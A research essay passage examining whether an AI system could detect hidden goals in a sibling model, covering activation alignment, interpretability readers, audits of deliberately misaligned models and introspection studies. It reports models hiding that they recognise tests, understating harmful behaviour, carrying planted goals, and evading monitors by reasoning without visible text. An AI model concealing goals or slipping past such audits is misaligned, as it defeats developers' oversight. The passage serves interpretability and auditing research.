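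One could also try to find the rotation from the token embeddings, since sibling runs embed the same tokens. This would need only the weights, but it would align the networks only at their input, and later layers might need a different rotation.

A system that holds its sibling's weights can run the sibling, so the need for activations is not an obstacle in itself. The difficulty is choosing the text. On Pythia-70m, McCann fitted each rotation to the activations for 65,536 tokens. Suppose that a goal affects the activations on only one token in a million. The chance that such a sample contains even one of these tokens is

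1 − (1 − 0.000001)^65,536 ≈ 6%

The alignment could then be excellent on ordinary text and say nothing about the goal.

### Finding what represents a goal

When models share a base, a reader can concentrate on what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues used two methods to turn δ into words. For the first, Patchscope, they wrote a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow, inserted a scaled copy of δ at the last position, and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a student that had learned to love cats from numbers its teacher generated, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For the second, they added δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same student wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

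They then tested whether this information reveals the purpose of fine-tuning in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat-loving student. An agent based on GPT-5 described what each model had learned, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For a 2, the description had to identify the broad topic or aim, and higher grades required specific details.

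| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to each model | 39% | 1% |

Comparing activations therefore revealed much more than questioning the models did. But these models are an easy case, because all the examples for one model share a topic, and the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The mixing also sometimes weakened the planted beliefs, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. A goal acquired from varied training may be equally hard to find this way.

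The word-direction method of Amjith and colleagues comes closer to reading weights alone, since it never runs the student. Among 30 possible answers, such as 30 animals, it ranked the right one first for 25 of 30 students. Ranking the same options by how likely the student was to name them as its favourite put the right one first for at most 17. The method still worked on students with much larger weight updates, though slightly less well. However, it can only rank candidates from a list, and a list of single English words would not include a goal such as "cooperate until nobody is watching".

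Sibling runs do not share a pretrained model that could be subtracted as a baseline. If the sibling was fine-tuned, a model could compare it with its own pretrained version, but any model with access to those pretrained weights could do the same, sibling or not. Without this comparison, the model has to interpret the sibling's activations as they are.

A model could look for a sibling's goals with a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. If two runs differed only by a rotation, a probe for one would work on the other once the probe's weights were rotated the same way. The closest evidence comes from McCann's SAE latents, which are probes with a threshold. Even after rotation, their average correlations between sibling Pythia-70m runs were at most 0.44. Probes for broader properties may transfer better, since they don't depend on one narrow threshold, but a probe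 that worked well in one run could still miss many cases in another.

Readers that produce text are more flexible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. They used reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

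Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild an activation, whether or not they are true. In the experiments, the descriptions became more informative during training, but a model using them to decide whether to trust a sibling would still have to check each one by other means.

Both halves of the reader start as copies of the model they interpret. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this usually works better than starting from a different model. A system trying to read its sibling would therefore probably do best to train a copy of the sibling as the reader instead of using itself. The comparison covers other models in general, though, and a sibling might make a better reader than an unrelated model.

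### Showing that it drives behaviour

A model can represent a topic without having a goal about it. For instance, a chat assistant has to represent burglary to explain how burglars work, whether or not it would help with a burglary. To tell these cases apart, a reader can change the representation and see whether the model behaves differently.

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of the direction δ by replacing the part of a fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2) and the original is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). In all three models they tested, this made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of them, it also made the model better at predicting ordinary text. So the direction did affect the models' predictions, but the effect looks more like overfitting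 to a topic than like a goal, since a model can mention cats everywhere without trying to bring about anything that involves cats.

Amjith and colleagues found a similar gap between topic and attitude in weights. They applied their method to 19 students whose teachers hated owls, cats or the colour crimson. The highest-scoring words were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing was not in any student's top ten. They then adjusted the scoring and ranked 90 phrases. Each of 30 names appeared alone, after "love" and after "hate". The right phrase, such as "hate owl", came first for 11 of the 19 students. For 18 of the 19, "hate" with the right name ranked above "love" with the same name.

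At least two of the three students of cat-hating teachers must be among those 18, yet students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers did. The weights contained the teacher's attitude, but anyone who used it to predict the students' answers would have been wrong.

Shortcuts for estimating what a part of a network does can also fail. A popular one multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as an activation changes, by the change in activation that removing the part would cause. McCann compared these estimates with the measured effects of removing each of the six layers of a Pythia-70m run and found a correlation of 0.05. A slower method, which averages the gradient over many small steps between the removed and intact states, reached 0.98. The test covered only six layers and eight short texts, but the shortcut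 also did badly in the bracket networks. To find out whether a direction matters, a reader should therefore run the network with that direction changed and measure the effect.

Researchers would have to repeat such tests in each sibling network. McCann did not test whether rotated steering vectors have the intended effect in a sibling, so for now, evidence that a direction drives behaviour in one run is only a reason to look for a counterpart in another.

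### Ruling out a missed goal

A system deciding whether to trust another needs to know that a harmful goal is absent, which is harder to show than that a known goal is present. High explained variance is only weak evidence of that absence. The following example is arithmetic, not an experimental finding.

Suppose that a map from a sibling's activations to the reader's own explains 95% of the variance. Scale the activations so that their total variance is 1, which makes their typical length about 1 after subtracting the mean. Now suppose that one direction represents a goal, with a value of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is

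0.001 · (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1% of the total. On the tokens where the goal is active, its signal is as large as a typical activation as a whole. Even so, the missing 5% has room for about 50 such goals, and a map that explains 99.9% could still miss one completely.

This shows only that a goal could be there. The unexplained part may be mostly noise and small differences in how the networks represent ordinary text. A careful reader could also look for tokens on which the map fails badly, where a goal this strong would stand out. But the reader needs text that activates the goal, and a sample of ordinary text may not include any if the sibling pursues the goal only in rare situations.

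Audits face the same problem. *Diff Mining* (2026), by Kocher, West and colleagues, is a newer method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A summary by MATS, a research training programme, reports that it found more than a third of the biases researchers had planted in models, without questions aimed at them. This is useful for finding problems, but the method could have missed up to two thirds of the biases.

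The value of a clean result depends heavily on this rate. Suppose that an audit finds a hidden goal with probability q when there is one and never raises a false alarm. If the probability of a hidden goal was P before the audit, the probability after a clean result is

P(1 − q) / [P(1 − q) + 1 − P]

In the experiments with narrow fine-tuning, the agent found the broad aim 91% of the time. If q is 91% and P is 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1%. If q is one third, a clean audit lowers it only to about 7%.

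Repeating an audit helps only if it failed by chance. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator gets 16 attempts with each set of tools to find the behaviour planted in a model. Some tools change how the investigator prompts the model, while others read or alter the model's activations. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 16 would succeed 81% of the time. But a behaviour that the tools cannot detect would stay hidden however often the investigator tried. Researchers can measure detection rates only for goals they know about, and a goal that arose by accident in training could be harder to find than any they planted.

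Showing that a preference is absent is more realistic when the preference is simple and the models share a base. Amjith and colleagues compared their students with ten students trained on numbers from a teacher with no planted preference. A threshold on the word scores that flagged 90% of the students with a preference flagged none of these ten. However, the researchers knew what they had planted when they set the threshold, and the students differed from the base model only in a small set of added weights.

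To rule out every goal in a sibling run, a reader would need a nearly complete account of how the network works. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to produce one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025) describe a shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they can make measurable progress. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) describes a similar change in Anthropic's team, which now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

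Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models reveal less in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

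Developers use these tools with full access to a model's weights, training data and earlier versions. A system inspecting a sibling might have only the weights, so it would have at least as much trouble ruling out anything that developers cannot yet rule out in their own models.

### Whether a model knows itself better than its sibling

A model might also try to infer a sibling's goals from its own. This would help if the model had reliable knowledge of its own goals and its sibling's goals were similar. Researchers have tested the first condition by comparing how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well other models predict it.

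In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their answer to a question. They then trained other models to predict the first models' behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others did, which the researchers took as a sign that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that no outside observer has.

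But the other models in this comparison had different designs and training data, so a model might predict itself better simply because none of the others resembles it as closely. A near-identical sibling makes a fairer comparison. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) included pairs of such siblings among 21 open models.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

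direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For example, if S₁ is four times as likely as S₂, the direct preference is log 4 ≈ 1.39. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match a sibling's.

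On 294 pairs of sentences that at least some models disagreed about, a model's answers matched the direct preferences of versions of the same model trained from different random seeds about as well as they matched its own. Pairing a model with itself gave no additional advantage once the analysis accounted for how similar two models' direct preferences were. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even on nonsense text without a correct answer.

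A model's answers were thus about equally poor guides to itself and to its sibling. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. The seed variants all came from the OLMo 2 family, and if they shared part of their pretraining, they are closer to shared-base models than to sibling runs. The tests also concern grammar and word choice, so they don't show whether a model has better access to its goals.

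Other tests also found little or no privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. When one model was trained on the claims about the other, it judged them just as well as the other model did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models can tell how much randomness went into choosing their words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they judged this no better for themselves than for other models.

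*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studied behaviour that is closer to goals. The researchers asked models whether they would give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared the answers with what the models did. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself. Other models' self-descriptions also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own. When models answered in the first person, they understated their harmful behaviour. A model that used its own self-description to judge a sibling would therefore learn mainly what AI assistants tend to do, with a bias in the sibling's favour.

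Researchers disagree about how to interpret the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to access to their learned abstractions. It doesn't treat this as evidence that they are aware of how they process information. If this explanation is right, siblings that learned similar abstractions should predict each other almost as well as they predict themselves, as Song, Mahowald and Hu found for language.

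### Whether goals need matching circuits at all

An optimist can reply that reading a sibling's goal may not require matching the networks part by part. A goal that influences a model's decisions in many situations may be represented more prominently than a narrow feature, such as one for a rare abbreviation. Sibling runs with the same later training might then share the goal in broad outline, even if their middle-layer attention heads and many of their circuits differ.

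Networks may also be easier to interpret than many researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons, an idea called superposition. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion about the image classifier InceptionV1 to its architecture and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture.

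If this holds for language models, a reader could interpret each network without aligning it with another. But Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and even knowing what every neuron does would not immediately reveal a network's goals.

If a system can read another network's goals by running it, training a copy of it to describe its own activations, and testing the results, it could do the same with a network of a different design. This weakens the case that siblings have a special advantage. A shared pretrained base clearly helps, because the reader can subtract one model's weights from the other's. A shared recipe without shared weights has shown no comparable benefit so far, apart from a rotation that carries over part of what the reader knows about itself.

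The broad outline of a goal may also be the least useful part to learn. Two assistants could both represent "help the user" in a way that is easy to find in their weights, yet act differently when helping one user harms someone else. In refusals, where such conflicts are common, sibling runs were only slightly more alike than models trained on different data.

An experiment could test whether a shared training recipe makes a model's goals easier to read. Researchers would pretrain several sibling runs, plant the same goal in some and different goals in others, and mix the examples with enough ordinary text to remove the easy traces. They would then build a reader for one run, use a rotation to apply it to the others, and compare it with a reader built for an unrelated model. If the sibling's reader identified the goals more often, and also correctly indicated when no goal had been planted,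 a shared recipe would help in reading goals. If both readers did equally well, goals might be readable, but being a sibling would not make them easier to read.
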